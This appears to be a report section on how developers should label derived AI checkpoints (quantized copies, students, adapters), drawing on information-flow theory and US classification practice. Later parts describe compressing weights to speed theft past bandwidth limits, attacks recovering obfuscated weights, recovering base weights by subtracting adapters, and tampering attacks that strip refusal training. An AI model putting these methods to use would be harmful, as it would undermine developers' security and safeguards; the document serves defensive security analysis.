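Mauling is altering data that one can't read. Cecchetti and colleagues prevent it with transparent endorsement, a rule that lets a program endorse information only if the person who provided it could have read it. Nonmalleable information flow combines this rule with robust declassification.

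The remedy in the auction is to label Alice's bid as hers alone, so that it can no longer flow into Bob's. This label is less restrictive than the original, which required both bidders' consent. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026) emphasise in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* that the original label's higher confidentiality made the auction less secure. Choosing the more restrictive label when in doubt is therefore not always safe, at least where people can alter data they can't read.

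Kanniwadi and Myers define all of these properties in one way. A program has a given property if, for every attack on it, some weaker attacker could have produced the same result. Suppose an attacker can read a variable that always contains 42. The program may still be secure, because an attacker who couldn't read anything could have written down 42 too. The properties differ in how weak that second attacker is:

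| Property | Can the weaker attacker read public data? | Can the weaker attacker change untrusted data? |
|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | No | No |
| Robust declassification | Yes | No |
| Transparent endorsement | No | Yes, but without mauling |
| Nonmalleable information flow | Yes | Yes, but without mauling |

They also proved that if a program written in a small language passes their checker, anything an attacker can do to it can also be done by an attacker who interacts with it only where it declassifies or endorses data. A proof-checking program has verified this result. Reviewers can therefore concentrate on those places. This depends on the checker having tracked every other flow, so a developer who wanted to review only the downgrades of its checkpoints would first need a complete lineage for each one.

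### Four principles for judging a definition

With so many definitions available, Sabelfeld and Sands proposed four principles for testing them.

*Semantic consistency* means that rewriting a part of a program that contains no declassification, without changing what that part does, should not change whether the program counts as secure. Rajani and colleagues give the example of a program that doubles a secret number and publishes 1 if the result is odd and 0 if it is even. The result is always even, so the program publishes 0 every time and reveals nothing about the secret. Most checkers would accept a program that just published 0 but reject this one because it uses the secret. A definition of security that relied on such a checker would violate semantic consistency.

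*Conservativity* means that a program with no declassification is secure exactly when it satisfies noninterference. A program that copies a secret to a public variable without declaring a release must count as insecure.

*Monotonicity of release* is the principle that adding a declassification to a secure program can't make it insecure. Reasonable policies can violate it. Suppose a message is encrypted by combining it with a random key of the same length. The key and the encrypted message are each harmless alone, but together they reveal the original, so a sensible policy permits the release of either one but not both. Now suppose a program releases the key and also contains a declassification of the encrypted message that reveals nothing about it. A rule that checks only whether declassifications are present, and not what they reveal, rejects this program but would accept it if someone deleted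 the harmless declassification.

*Non-occlusion* means that a permitted release must not hide a different leak. Delimited release fails here. Let h be secret and l public, and consider this program:

if true, set l to h × h; otherwise, set l to declassify(h × h).

The program always takes the first branch, which has no permission to release anything. Delimited release accepts it anyway, because the permission appears somewhere in the code. Some other definitions impose no checks after the last declared release, so an attacker can add a leak to the end of an approved program. A developer would make the equivalent mistake by letting the approval of one checkpoint cover whatever engineers later made from it.

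Sabelfeld and Sands use a deliberately naive definition of security to show why the first three principles aren't enough. It calls a program secure if any two runs that start with the same public data either look the same to the public or include at least one declassification. This satisfies semantic consistency, conservativity and monotonicity, but a program that makes one trivial release can also leak anything else and still count as secure.

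Sabelfeld and Sands checked ten definitions, and only robust declassification satisfied all four principles. It satisfied semantic consistency only if the attacker could notice a program overwriting a public variable with the same value. They treat a failure as a warning that needs an explanation, and don't mean the principles to be compulsory. A definition that satisfies all four can still allow an unwise release. For example, a payroll program that published every salary would be robust as long as no attacker could alter the program.

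### Counting the bits

Quantitative information flow measures how much information is released, usually in bits, which none of these definitions does. *Belief in Information Flow* describes policies of the form "at most k bits leak per execution" as a compromise between forbidding all leaks and permitting unlimited ones.

The usual measure starts from Shannon entropy, the uncertainty about a secret. If the secret has value x with probability πₓ, the entropy is

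H(π) = −Σ πₓ log₂ πₓ

and the leak is the average fall in entropy once an attacker has seen the output. A four-digit PIN chosen at random has about 13.3 bits of entropy. One wrong or right guess at a login screen leaks about 0.0015 bits on average, while printing the PIN leaks all 13.3. This captures the difference between the two programs, which noninterference treats alike. A limit per execution still needs a limit on the number of executions, because an attacker who can keep guessing will eventually find the PIN.

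The average can also be badly misleading. Suppose a secret key consists of 16 random bits, which gives 65,536 equally likely keys, and compare two programs:

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| What it publishes | The last three bits of the key | The whole key if its last three bits are all zero, and otherwise "no" |
| Average leak | 3 bits | About 2.2 bits |
| Attacker's chance of then guessing the key in one try | 1 in 8,192 | About 1 in 8 |

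Program B leaks fewer bits on average but is far more dangerous to anyone who relies on the key, because one time in eight it reveals the whole key. The other seven times it reveals almost nothing, which keeps the average down.

A measure called Bayes vulnerability avoids this mistake by using the last row of the table, the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try. That suits a key, but other attackers may want something else. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, let the analyst specify what the attacker wants. A gain function g(w, x) gives the benefit to the attacker of taking action w when the secret is x. The vulnerability of the secret is the attacker's expected gain from the best available action:

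V_g(π) = the largest value, over all actions w, of Σ πₓ g(w, x).

The action might be guessing part of the secret or a value close to it. The gain can be negative if a wrong guess would set off an alarm. A later paper, *An axiomatization of information flow measures* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2019), stresses that no single measure of leakage suits every situation.

Gain functions can represent harm, but someone has to supply the values. A competitor may learn from one leaked bit whether a merger is going ahead, which can do more harm than leaking a random twenty-bit serial number. Counting bits is an especially poor measure of harm for checkpoints, because an attacker gains from running the model and doesn't need to guess its weights. It would rank F's 4-bit copy far above a small adapter, regardless of what an attacker could do with each.

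### Applied to a checkpoint

Suppose an engineer proposes a Low label for one of the files derived from F, such as the student or the 4-bit copy.

To answer *what*, the engineer would have to name the abilities or training data that the file passes on from F, and give reasons to believe that nothing else comes with them. A developer that publishes a checkpoint releases the whole file, whereas an employer can average salaries before publishing them. The card attack also raises the question of whether somebody could combine this file with others already released and recover more of F than any one of them contains.

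Deciding who may lower a label involves both permission and influence. The first question is which developers and data providers have policies in the label, and whether all of them have agreed to lower it. The second is whether anyone who would benefit from a lower label chose the tests, or supplied data that shaped the file or its results.

To answer the *where* question, the engineer would have to identify the step in the lineage at which the label drops. The engineer would also have to check whether anything made from the file afterwards starts with the lower label, and whether there is another route from F to the public that avoids the review.

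*When* can the release happen? It might have to wait until an evaluation ends or another developer publishes a comparable model. Would the decision still be right if better elicitation, meaning efforts to bring out the most a model can do, later revealed abilities that the tests had missed?

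## What does government secrecy show about labels on derived material?

When government employees write new documents from classified ones, they carry over the old markings. They were already doing this by hand before ADEPT-50 automated it. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure* dates the first presidential order on classification to 1940. The current rules are in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which was still in force in September 2025, when officials issued new guidance under it. The White House began reviewing the rules in 2022 but had produced no new policies by the end of 2024.

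### Original and derivative classification

Original classification is the first decision that a piece of information needs protection. The official making it chooses a level based on the harm that disclosure could reasonably cause: "damage" to national security for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Few people may do this. The Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the system from within the National Archives, counted 1,661 officials with delegated authority in its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). These officials record their decisions in classification guides for everyone else to follow.

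Derivative classification means carrying existing markings forward into a new document that quotes, paraphrases or summarises classified information. Most people with a security clearance may do this. If they use several sources, they must list them all and apply the latest declassification date. If they think the official who first classified the information was too cautious, they may formally challenge the decision, but they can't choose a lower level themselves.

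This is very close to a join, except that the label depends only on the information the writer used. ADEPT-50 would have labelled the analyst's lunch rota Secret because she had opened a Secret report first. Under the order, the rota is unclassified because nothing in it came from the report. This rule avoids a great deal of label creep, but it relies on a person who can read both documents and tell what information went from one to the other.

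### Portion marking and compilation

Portion marking makes that judgement easier. Writers mark each paragraph of a classified document separately, with (U) for unclassified, (C) for Confidential, (S) for Secret or (TS) for Top Secret, and the whole document takes the highest mark. Suppose a Secret report gives a base's address in a (U) paragraph and the date of a planned exercise in an (S) paragraph. A memo that repeats only the address is unclassified, and one that repeats the date is Secret. Under the order, writers must also put a small amount of classified material in a separate addendum where possible, so that the rest can circulate freely.

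People often label derived material badly. In fiscal 2024 the Information Security Oversight Office inspected 161 classified documents at five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34 per cent. The most common was citing "multiple sources" without listing them, so a later reviewer cannot trace where the label came from. One agency had reported creating hundreds of classified documents, but most were replies to emails or forwarded copies.

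The order also addresses the aggregation problem, which the join does not solve. Under its rule on compilation, an official may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a sensitive connection that none of them reveals alone. For example, a navy might publish the weekly fuel deliveries to each of its depots. No single figure is sensitive, but a table of all of them might show which port a fleet is about to leave. The table's label is then higher than the join of its parts' labels. There is no formula for finding such connections, so somebody has to notice them, ideally before all the items are published.

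### Tens of millions of decisions

Almost all classification is derivative. The National Archives' *Information Security Oversight Office Releases its Annual Report to the President* (2017) gives the figures for fiscal 2016. The Information Security Oversight Office's *2017 Report to the President* gives those for 2017, except the page count, which comes from Unredacted's *ISOO’s FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019). Unredacted is the blog of the National Security Archive, a private research group that campaigns for open records.

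| Fiscal year | Original decisions | Derivative decisions | Pages reviewed for declassification | Share declassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 39,240 | 55.2 million | 102 million | 43% |
| 2017 | 58,501 | Over 49 million | 84 million | About 55% |

There were about 1,400 derivative decisions for each original one in 2016, and more than 800 in 2017. Restraint by the original classifiers therefore does little directly to reduce the total. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2016) noted that reported original decisions fell from 258,633 in 2005 to 53,425 in 2015. There were still 55 million derivative decisions in 2016.

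The derivative counts are rough. Agencies extrapolate them from samples, and the oversight office finds the results hard to verify. The State Department's inspector general found that the department's count of decisions had left out classified documents created in the Secretary of State's own office. The oversight office dropped the counts from its report for fiscal 2018, and its report for 2024 doesn't include them either. The counts are good enough to show that inherited labels vastly outnumber fresh decisions, but they can't show how many of those labels are too high.

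### Why people mark high

An employee who discloses classified information can lose a clearance or a job, and may go to prison. The order also allows sanctions for classifying information improperly, but over-marking is not in itself a crime, and hardly anyone can catch it. An inspection of 161 documents is tiny compared with the tens of millions of classification decisions made each year. Copying the source's marking is also less work than deciding whether the new document needs it.

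To limit overclassification, the order forbids officials to classify information if there is significant doubt about whether it needs protection. But that rule applies to the original decision, and by the time a derivative classifier sees the information, someone else has already resolved the doubt.

Formal challenges to classification are rare. In fiscal 2017, people inside the system made 721, about one for every 68,000 derivative decisions, and only three came from the six largest intelligence agencies. Reviewers upheld the classification in 88 per cent of the challenges and overturned it at least partly in 8 per cent. This might mean that most labels are right, or that reviewers have the same incentives as the people who applied the labels.

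The case for marking high is that marking too low can do irreversible harm. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*, quoted a former official who said careless declassification could ruin cyber exploits, damage foreign relationships and cause deaths. The DoD Inspector General (2025) examined a smaller lapse, in which somebody used a personal phone and the messaging app Signal to send nonpublic information about air strikes two to four hours before they began. The inspector general found that this risked harm to personnel and to the mission, and also recommended a review of portion marking at the military command concerned.

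This is a good reason to be cautious with new material, but it is less persuasive as a defence of the whole system, because excessive secrecy also harms security. The oversight office warned in 2018 that too much classification hinders the sharing needed to respond to threats. Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010, yet the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) still describes over-classification as a chronic obstacle to sharing intelligence.

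### Deadlines and appeals

If nobody has a reason to lower a label, it may stay in place indefinitely, so the order sets a deadline. Classified records of permanent historical value are declassified on 31 December of the year in which they turn 25, even if nobody has reviewed them. Records from 2001 reach that date at the end of 2026.

Agencies can seek exemptions from the deadline on nine grounds, including protecting human intelligence sources, war plans and information that would help build weapons of mass destruction. An agency must explain why it needs an exemption and name a date or event that will end it, as the Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2025-01* (2025) sets out. The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members come from several departments, can refuse the request. If the agency's head then appeals to the President, the information stays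 classified until the President decides. Much narrower exemptions apply after 50 years, and agencies need special permission to keep anything secret beyond 75.

Agencies therefore review records before the deadline to find what they may withhold, which explains the tens of millions of pages in the table. Some reviews are pass-fail, so one sensitive sentence keeps a whole document secret. The oversight office has recommended redaction instead, where resources allow. The State Department had too many diplomatic cables for people to read, and by June 2024 it had put 450,000 of them through AI-assisted review.

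Anyone may also ask an agency to review a particular document. If the agency refuses, the requester can eventually take the case to the appeals panel. The National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019) and the oversight office's report for 2024 give these results:

| Period | Documents decided | Declassified in full | Declassified in part | Refusal upheld |
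|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2019 | 3,168 | 32% | 43% | 25% |
| Fiscal 2018 | 145 | 38% | 39% | 23% |
| Fiscal 2019 | 88 | 25% | 28% | 47% |
| Fiscal 2024 | 33 | 61% | 18% | 21% |

Over roughly its first two decades, the panel released at least some material from three of every four documents that agencies had refused to release in full. In fiscal 2017 it fully upheld agencies' decisions for only 7 per cent of documents.

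These figures show that outsiders looking at the same document often disagree with the agency that owns it. They are not an error rate for classified documents in general, because requesters choose what to appeal, and some are very good at it. Between 2015 and 2019, three frequent appellants accounted for 412 documents, and the panel released 363 of them at least in part. Many of the records are also decades old, and a label may have been right when it was applied. Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) says that the panel's example has had no appreciable effect on how some agencies behave.

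The panel is also very slow. In fiscal 2024 it decided 14 appeals, closed another 44 for administrative reasons and received 34 new ones, with about 1,200 waiting. At that rate it would need about 50 years to clear the queue.

### Born secret

Nuclear weapons information follows a different rule. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, all data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it. So is data about producing the special nuclear material that weapons need, or about using that material to generate energy. People call such data "born secret" because its status depends only on its subject, and no official has to make an original decision to classify it.

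The government reads the Atomic Energy Act as defining Restricted Data by its content, regardless of its origin. On that reading, a physicist who has never held a clearance creates Restricted Data by working out a bomb design from textbooks, while a canteen menu from a weapons laboratory is not Restricted Data. Executive Order 13526, by contrast, covers only information that the government owns, controls or had somebody produce.

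The government tested this reading in 1979, when *The Progressive*, an American magazine, planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had relied on public sources and interviews. A federal judge temporarily blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. No higher court ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. The episode also showed that a label does little to protect information once outsiders can work it out for themselves.

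Judging information by its subject doesn't prevent over-classification either. The statute defines Restricted Data broadly enough to cover harmless facts. Officials then have to declassify those facts deliberately, and the 25-year deadline doesn't apply to them.

For AI models, the nearest equivalent would be a label based on what a checkpoint can do, regardless of who made it or which parent it came from. A harmless student of F would be Low, and a dangerous model would be High even if it had no connection to F. Lawmakers writing AI rules have faced the same choice between classifying models by their origin and by their capabilities.

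### From documents to model files

In the ten-artefact example, the developer labelled one file, F, High, and seven other files inherited the label. This is derivative classification on a small scale. A mistake about F would spread to everything made from it, so periodically reviewing the original decision may do more good than disputing the label on each derived file.

The source list also carries over well to checkpoints, as a record of their lineage. Government writers forget to attach it, but a training system can record its inputs every time it runs. The compilation rule carries over too, at least as a warning that two files that are harmless separately might be harmful once somebody merges them.

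The comparison fails at portion marking. A reviewer can black out the paragraph with the exercise date and release the rest of the report. Nobody can readily do that to a checkpoint, so the reviewer has to release or withhold all of it. Adapters are a partial exception, because if the base model is Low and only the fine-tune is sensitive, the developer can restrict the adapter separately, like a classified addendum.

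A derivative classifier can also read a memo about the lunch rota, see that the secret isn't in it, and leave it unclassified. An engineer who opens a student model's file sees only numbers, and so has to test the model to judge whether it contains anything sensitive.

A war plan usually becomes less sensitive once the war is over. A checkpoint can become less sensitive as comparable models appear, or more sensitive as elicitation improves. A deadline for reviewing the label would suit both, but a date on which the label automatically expires would suit only the war plan.

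The incentives may also differ. An official gains little by releasing a cable from 1961 and takes some risk. A company can earn a lot from a small student model that customers run on their own phones, and much less if the model has to stay inside a guarded data centre. Developers may well be tempted to label derived checkpoints too low, so the government's long record of over-marking is a poor guide to which mistake they will make.

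## Does a quantized or compressed copy stay as sensitive as the original?

In the ten-artefact example, F's 4-bit copy was labelled High because F was its only input. To justify a lower label, the developer would have to show that rounding the weights had removed whatever made F dangerous. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 are mostly evidence against that, because 4-bit copies usually keep nearly all of the original's ability, and some copies at about 2 bits keep most of it.

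### How the rounding works

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid and stores the number of that point. With b bits there are 2^b points to choose from, which means 16 points at 4 bits and only four at 2 bits. Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond 4 bits*, give the usual formulas. For a group of weights that runs from min to max,

s = (max − min) / (2^b − 1)

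z = round(−min / s)

q = clip(round(x / s) + z, 0, 2^b − 1)

x̂ = s(q − z)

Here s is the grid spacing and z is the grid number that stands for zero. The file stores the whole number q instead of the weight x, and "clip" keeps q within the grid. The model uses x̂ when it runs.

Take a group of four weights:

| Original weight | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | At 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | −0.300 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
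| 0.10 | 0.099 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.251 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

At 4 bits the spacing is 0.9 / 15 = 0.06 and z is 5. The second weight is stored as round(0.10 / 0.06) + 5 = 7, which converts back to 0.06 × (7 − 5) = 0.12. At 2 bits the spacing is 0.3, and the same weight rounds to 0. Real groups are larger, often 128 weights, so storing s and z for each group adds little to the file size.

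More careful methods run sample text, called calibration data, through the model and choose the rounding that changes each layer's output as little as possible. The calibration data is then another input to the copy, so its label belongs in the join. Other methods round several weights together. One of them keeps a table of 65,536 typical sets of eight weights and replaces each set in the model with the 16-bit number of a table entry, which uses 2 bits per weight.

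### What survives at 8 and 4 bits

Losses at 8 bits are hard to detect. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) gives results for a 9-billion-weight model that scored 91.5 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many academic subjects. Two 8-bit formats changed that score by +0.1 and −0.2 points, and two 4-bit formats changed it by −0.8 and −1.2. The largest 4-bit drop across ten tasks was 4.5 points, on a test of whether one statement follows from another.

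Exam questions of this kind are fairly easy for current models, and hard problems are a better guide to what a thief would get. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization*, tested full-size DeepSeek models, which have 671 billion weights. Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, and Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, covered smaller ones. All three groups used the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, and these are some of the scores in per cent:

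| Model | Weights | Original | About 4 bits | About 3 bits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 77.5 | 75.4 | 72.5 | Zhao and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 38.3 | 41.7 | 38.7 | Zhao and colleagues |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 70 billion | 65.6 | 66.7 | 46.7 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-30B | 30 billion | 86.7 | 86.7 | 83.3 | Lian and colleagues |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 8 billion | 42.2 | 42.2 | 11.1 | Zhang and colleagues |
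| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 76.7 | 73.3 | 63.3 | Lian and colleagues |

The test has only 30 questions, so one more right answer adds 3.3 points, and small differences in score are weak evidence. DeepSeek's originals are already at 8 bits, so going to 4 bits is a smaller reduction for them than for the other models. Even so, none of these models clearly got worse at 4 bits, while some scored much lower at 3 bits.

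The rounding method matters too. When Lian and colleagues applied simple rounding at 4 bits to Qwen3-4B, its AIME score fell from 76.7 to 50.0, while a more careful method gave 80.0. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, a 14-billion-weight model, was an exception, losing 13 to 20 points on AIME with every 4-bit method they tried. Another exception appears in *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), where a reasoning model did so much worse at 4 bits on law-school admission questions, AIME and graduate-level science that the researchers used only 8-bit copies from then on.

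Quantization lowers performance more on long inputs. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru et al., 2025) tested five models on tasks such as finding a fact buried in a very long text. The average loss was at most 0.8 points with 8-bit methods, and 1.8 to 6.9 points with three 4-bit methods. With the worst of the three, Llama-3.1 70B lost 59 points on one multilingual retrieval test, while Qwen-2.5 72B, which is about the same size, gained 0.6. So a developer can't assume that one model's losses will carry over to another.

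One drawback of quantization is extra computing time. Lian and colleagues found that 4-bit copies of Qwen3-30B wrote between 4 and 43 per cent more reasoning before they answered, depending on the method. At 3 bits, the worst copy of Qwen3-4B wrote nearly four times as much as the original. This makes the copies more expensive to run, but a thief can still use one that takes a little longer to reach the right answer.

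### Where quality breaks down

Rounding each weight separately fails abruptly below 4 bits. Sukthanker and colleagues tested two such methods on three models and averaged the scores from seven question-answering tests. At 4 bits, the better method kept scores within 2.3 points of the 16-bit original. At 2 bits, scores under both methods fell from above 70 per cent to about 29 per cent, which is what guessing would give, and the models scored zero on maths and programming.

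But a better method can produce a usable 2-bit model. With weights rounded in sets, the same three models kept about 90 per cent of their question-answering scores. They kept between 51 and 100 per cent of their maths and programming scores, and the largest model did best. Calibration data also had a large effect. A 2-bit copy of Phi-4-mini scored 12.2 on maths and programming when calibrated on web pages and 37.4 when calibrated on reasoning text. Two files of the same size from the same original can therefore differ a lot in what they can do.

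Very large models lose surprisingly little ability when quantized. Zhang and colleagues tested versions of DeepSeek-R1 that use more bits for some parts than for others. The original averaged 83.1 per cent on three reasoning tests, compared with 84.8 for the copy averaging 2.51 bits per weight and 78.7 for the one averaging 1.58 bits.

A quantized model can score nearly as well as the original on easy tests even when it does much worse on hard ones. When Zhao and colleagues applied a standard 2-bit format to DeepSeek-V3, its MMLU score fell only from 88.1 to 84.3, but its AIME score fell from 38.3 to 15.4. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports a similar case at 3 bits, in which a model lost one point on school arithmetic problems and more than 15 on AIME.

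A low score can also exaggerate the damage. Sukthanker and colleagues found that a 2-bit copy of Qwen3-30B scored 40.5 per cent on hard maths problems, compared with 72.1 for the original, partly because it kept repeating itself. Changing one setting to discourage repetition raised the copy's score to 63.4 and the original's to 77.1. Further training can also recover ability. *ReQAT* (2026) trains a model while simulating 4-bit rounding, so that the weights adapt to it. A 14-billion-weight model trained this way scored 68.0 on AIME at 4 bits. The same model scored 56.8 when it was trained normally on the same amount of text and then rounded, and 64.8 when it wasn't rounded. Anyone who wants to use a damaged copy can try the same remedies, so a poor first score is weak evidence that the ability has gone.

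### Bits lost and ability lost

Quantizing a model's weights from 16 bits to 4 removes three quarters of the stored bits, or 12 trillion bits for a model with a trillion weights, but the model usually keeps most of its ability. The number of bits removed therefore doesn't measure how much sensitivity has been lost.

A smaller compressed copy can perform better than a larger one. Zhao and colleagues compared two 3-bit versions of DeepSeek-R1. The standard version took up 298 gigabytes and lost 1.8 per cent of the original's average score. Their own version, which used more bits for the parts that seemed most important and fewer elsewhere, took up 281 gigabytes and lost 0.3 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also showed that parts of a model differ in importance. Rounding a single table of weights in a model's final layer to 3 bits reduced average accuracy by 16.3 per cent.

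Pruning, which removes weights altogether, can do more damage than storing them in fewer bits. When Zhang and colleagues removed half the weights from the 70-billion-weight model in the table, its AIME score fell from 65.6 to 23.3, whereas keeping every weight but storing it in a quarter of the bits had done no measurable harm. The pruned model still scored 97.6 per cent on a test of reasoning about time, so the damage was selective. An 8-billion-weight model that lost 30 per cent of its weights dropped only from 42.2 to 41.1 on AIME.

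8-bit and 4-bit copies should therefore keep the original's label unless there is specific evidence to the contrary. If F is only just above a capability threshold, a small loss could bring the copy below it. But a loss of one or two points is about as large as the noise in many of these tests, and whoever obtains the copy may be able to reverse it. The case for a lower label is stronger for a 2-bit or heavily pruned copy, provided the developer has tested that particular file on hard tasks and tried to restore its lost capabilities.

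This evidence has two weaknesses. First, all the named models have published weights, and most are far smaller than the frontier models that developers guard most closely. Since the largest models tended to tolerate rounding best, the results probably overstate how much ability a frontier model would lose. Second, mathematics and programming scores are only a stand-in for dangerous abilities. A model might lose its knowledge of some rare subject sooner than its skill at algebra, and these tests would mostly miss that.

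### Smaller files are easier to steal

A quantized copy also takes less time to send out of a building. Suppose a developer limits all outgoing data from its protected servers to 1 megabyte per second, a figure chosen only for illustration. The time needed to send a whole model is

time = (number of weights × bits per weight / 8) / 1,000,000 bytes per second

| Model | File size | Time to send |
|---|---|---|
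| 1 trillion weights at 16 bits | 2 terabytes | 23 days |
| 1 trillion weights at 4 bits | 500 gigabytes | 6 days |
| 1 trillion weights at 2 bits | 250 gigabytes | 3 days |
| 20 billion weights at 4 bits | 10 gigabytes | Under 3 hours |

A security team has more than three weeks to notice the first transfer, but less than a working day for the last. The 4-bit copy of the large model can do nearly everything the original can and takes a quarter of the time to steal, so there is a case for guarding it more closely than the original.

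The physical limit in the draft SL5 standard works this way, and should hold even if nobody detects the theft. Thiergart and colleagues leave each developer to set the limit based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects. Larger transfers would have to go on encrypted physical media. The draft assumes that protected models are "substantially larger" than the outputs that need to leave, and requires other controls where they aren't.

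For a trillion-weight model the assumption looks reasonable, as long as the developer bases the limit on the smallest useful copy. If the 16-bit file takes 23 days to steal under a given limit, the 4-bit file takes only 6. The developer would have to cut the limit to 250 kilobytes per second to make the 4-bit file take 23 days. Brown, Rivera and colleagues found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (January 2026) that weights can be compressed further when the model doesn't need to run quickly in its compressed form. A thief may therefore be able to take a useful copy that is smaller than any the developer runs for its users.

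The assumption fails for the 20-billion-weight model, which might be a small student. To make stealing its 4-bit file take 23 days, the developer would have to limit outgoing data to 5 kilobytes per second, or roughly 800 words of plain English a second, shared among everyone who uses the protected servers. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the outgoing data, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. A company with thousands of automated researchers would probably still need more than 800 words a second. So if a small model deserves a High label, its developer can't rely on a bandwidth limit to protect it.

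### Formats meant to hide the weights

Some researchers have tried to avoid the problem by transforming the weights before release, so that customers can run a model on their own machines without learning the original values. If this worked, a developer could keep F High and give the transformed copy a lower label, but the published schemes have a poor record so far.

TaylorMLP, a weight release scheme, was supposed to let people run a released model at reduced speed while concealing many of its weights. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, tested it on six models with up to 13 billion weights. They recovered between 99.8 and 100 per cent of the concealed weights, to within 1 per cent of their true values. The work took less than ten minutes per model on an ordinary computer and cost at most $0.22.

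Other schemes rely on a trusted execution environment, a part of a chip that even the device's owner can't look into. This environment is too slow to run a whole language model, so the schemes disguise most of the weights and let the device's ordinary processor do the heavy calculation. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found a weakness shared by several of these schemes, including ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO, all published at leading conferences in 2025. They exploited the weakness to build substitutes that performed about as well as the protected models.

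Zhou and colleagues also designed a stronger disguise. Against it, their attack did no better on average than an attacker who could see only the model's answers. They don't claim the disguise is secure in general, because they tested it only against their existing attack and did not adapt that attack to the new design. The largest model they tested had 1.5 billion weights.

Yang and colleagues want designers to state exactly what a format is meant to prevent, prove that it does so under explicit assumptions, and then have people attack it before release. They also note that hiding the exact weights is a fairly weak goal, because an attacker may be able to run the model efficiently without recovering them. A developer that lowered the label on a disguised copy would also be relying on nobody ever breaking the disguise.

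## What do fine-tuned models, adapters and merges carry over from their parents?

Quantization changes the weights slightly and tries to leave the model's behaviour alone. Fine-tuning may also change the weights only slightly, but its purpose is to change behaviour, so it can add abilities, hide them or damage them. If W is one table of the parent's weights, the fine-tuned table is

W′ = W + ΔW

where ΔW contains all the changes. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) compares several such tables in Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, before and after fine-tuning on common-sense questions. Their overall mathematical structure hardly changed, except that the strongest patterns in each table grew stronger. If F behaves in the same way, a fine-tune of F is still mostly F.

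In the usual adapter design, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, the change is the product of two thin tables:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, is small. A full ΔW contains d × k numbers, while B and A together contain only r(d + k). For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the counts are:

| What the file stores | Numbers | Share of the full change |
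|---|---|---|
| Full ΔW | 16,777,216 | 100% |
| Adapter of rank 64 | 524,288 | 3.1% |
| Adapter of rank 16 | 131,072 | 0.8% |
| Adapter of rank 8 | 65,536 | 0.4% |

An adapter can't express every possible change to W, but it often performs about as well as full fine-tuning.

### Three files to label

An engineer can add the product of an adapter's matrices, BA, to the base model's weights W and save the result as an ordinary checkpoint, instead of keeping B and A separate. A developer may therefore have to label a full fine-tuned model, an adapter for a secret base model, or an adapter for a base model that anybody can download.

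Whoever steals a full fine-tune of F can run it at once, with most of F's abilities intact. It should start with F's label.

An adapter for F also starts High, because F's weights shaped it during training. But nobody can run B and A without W, and on their own they are a list of corrections to unknown numbers. If F stays secret and the fine-tuning data were harmless, the developer could reasonably guard the adapter less closely than F. That would stop being safe if the developer published the full fine-tune as well, because anyone could then subtract one file from the other:

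(W + BA) − BA = W

Each file might look acceptable to a reviewer who saw only that one, but together they give away F's exact weights.

An adapter for a public base model is as useful to an outsider as a full model, since anyone can download the base. Its label depends entirely on the data and skills that fine-tuning added. *S-LoRA* (2023) put the number of adapters made for language and image models in the hundreds of thousands.

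### Refusal training

Developers commonly train models to refuse dangerous requests before release. A refusal-trained copy could carry a lower label than the original if this training removed the dangerous ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, describes a view in which safety training often acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses abilities without removing them.

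In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well refusals survive when someone modifies the model. They ran nine attacks on 21 open models with up to 8 billion weights, and tried 40 settings for each pairing of attack and model. A score from 0 to 1 measured how fully and convincingly the model answered harmful requests. For each attack, they took the most damaging setting that lowered the model's score on exam questions by no more than a tenth. This limit matters because a model that agrees to everything may no longer be competent enough to help. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under their worst attack, including five versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to resist tampering.

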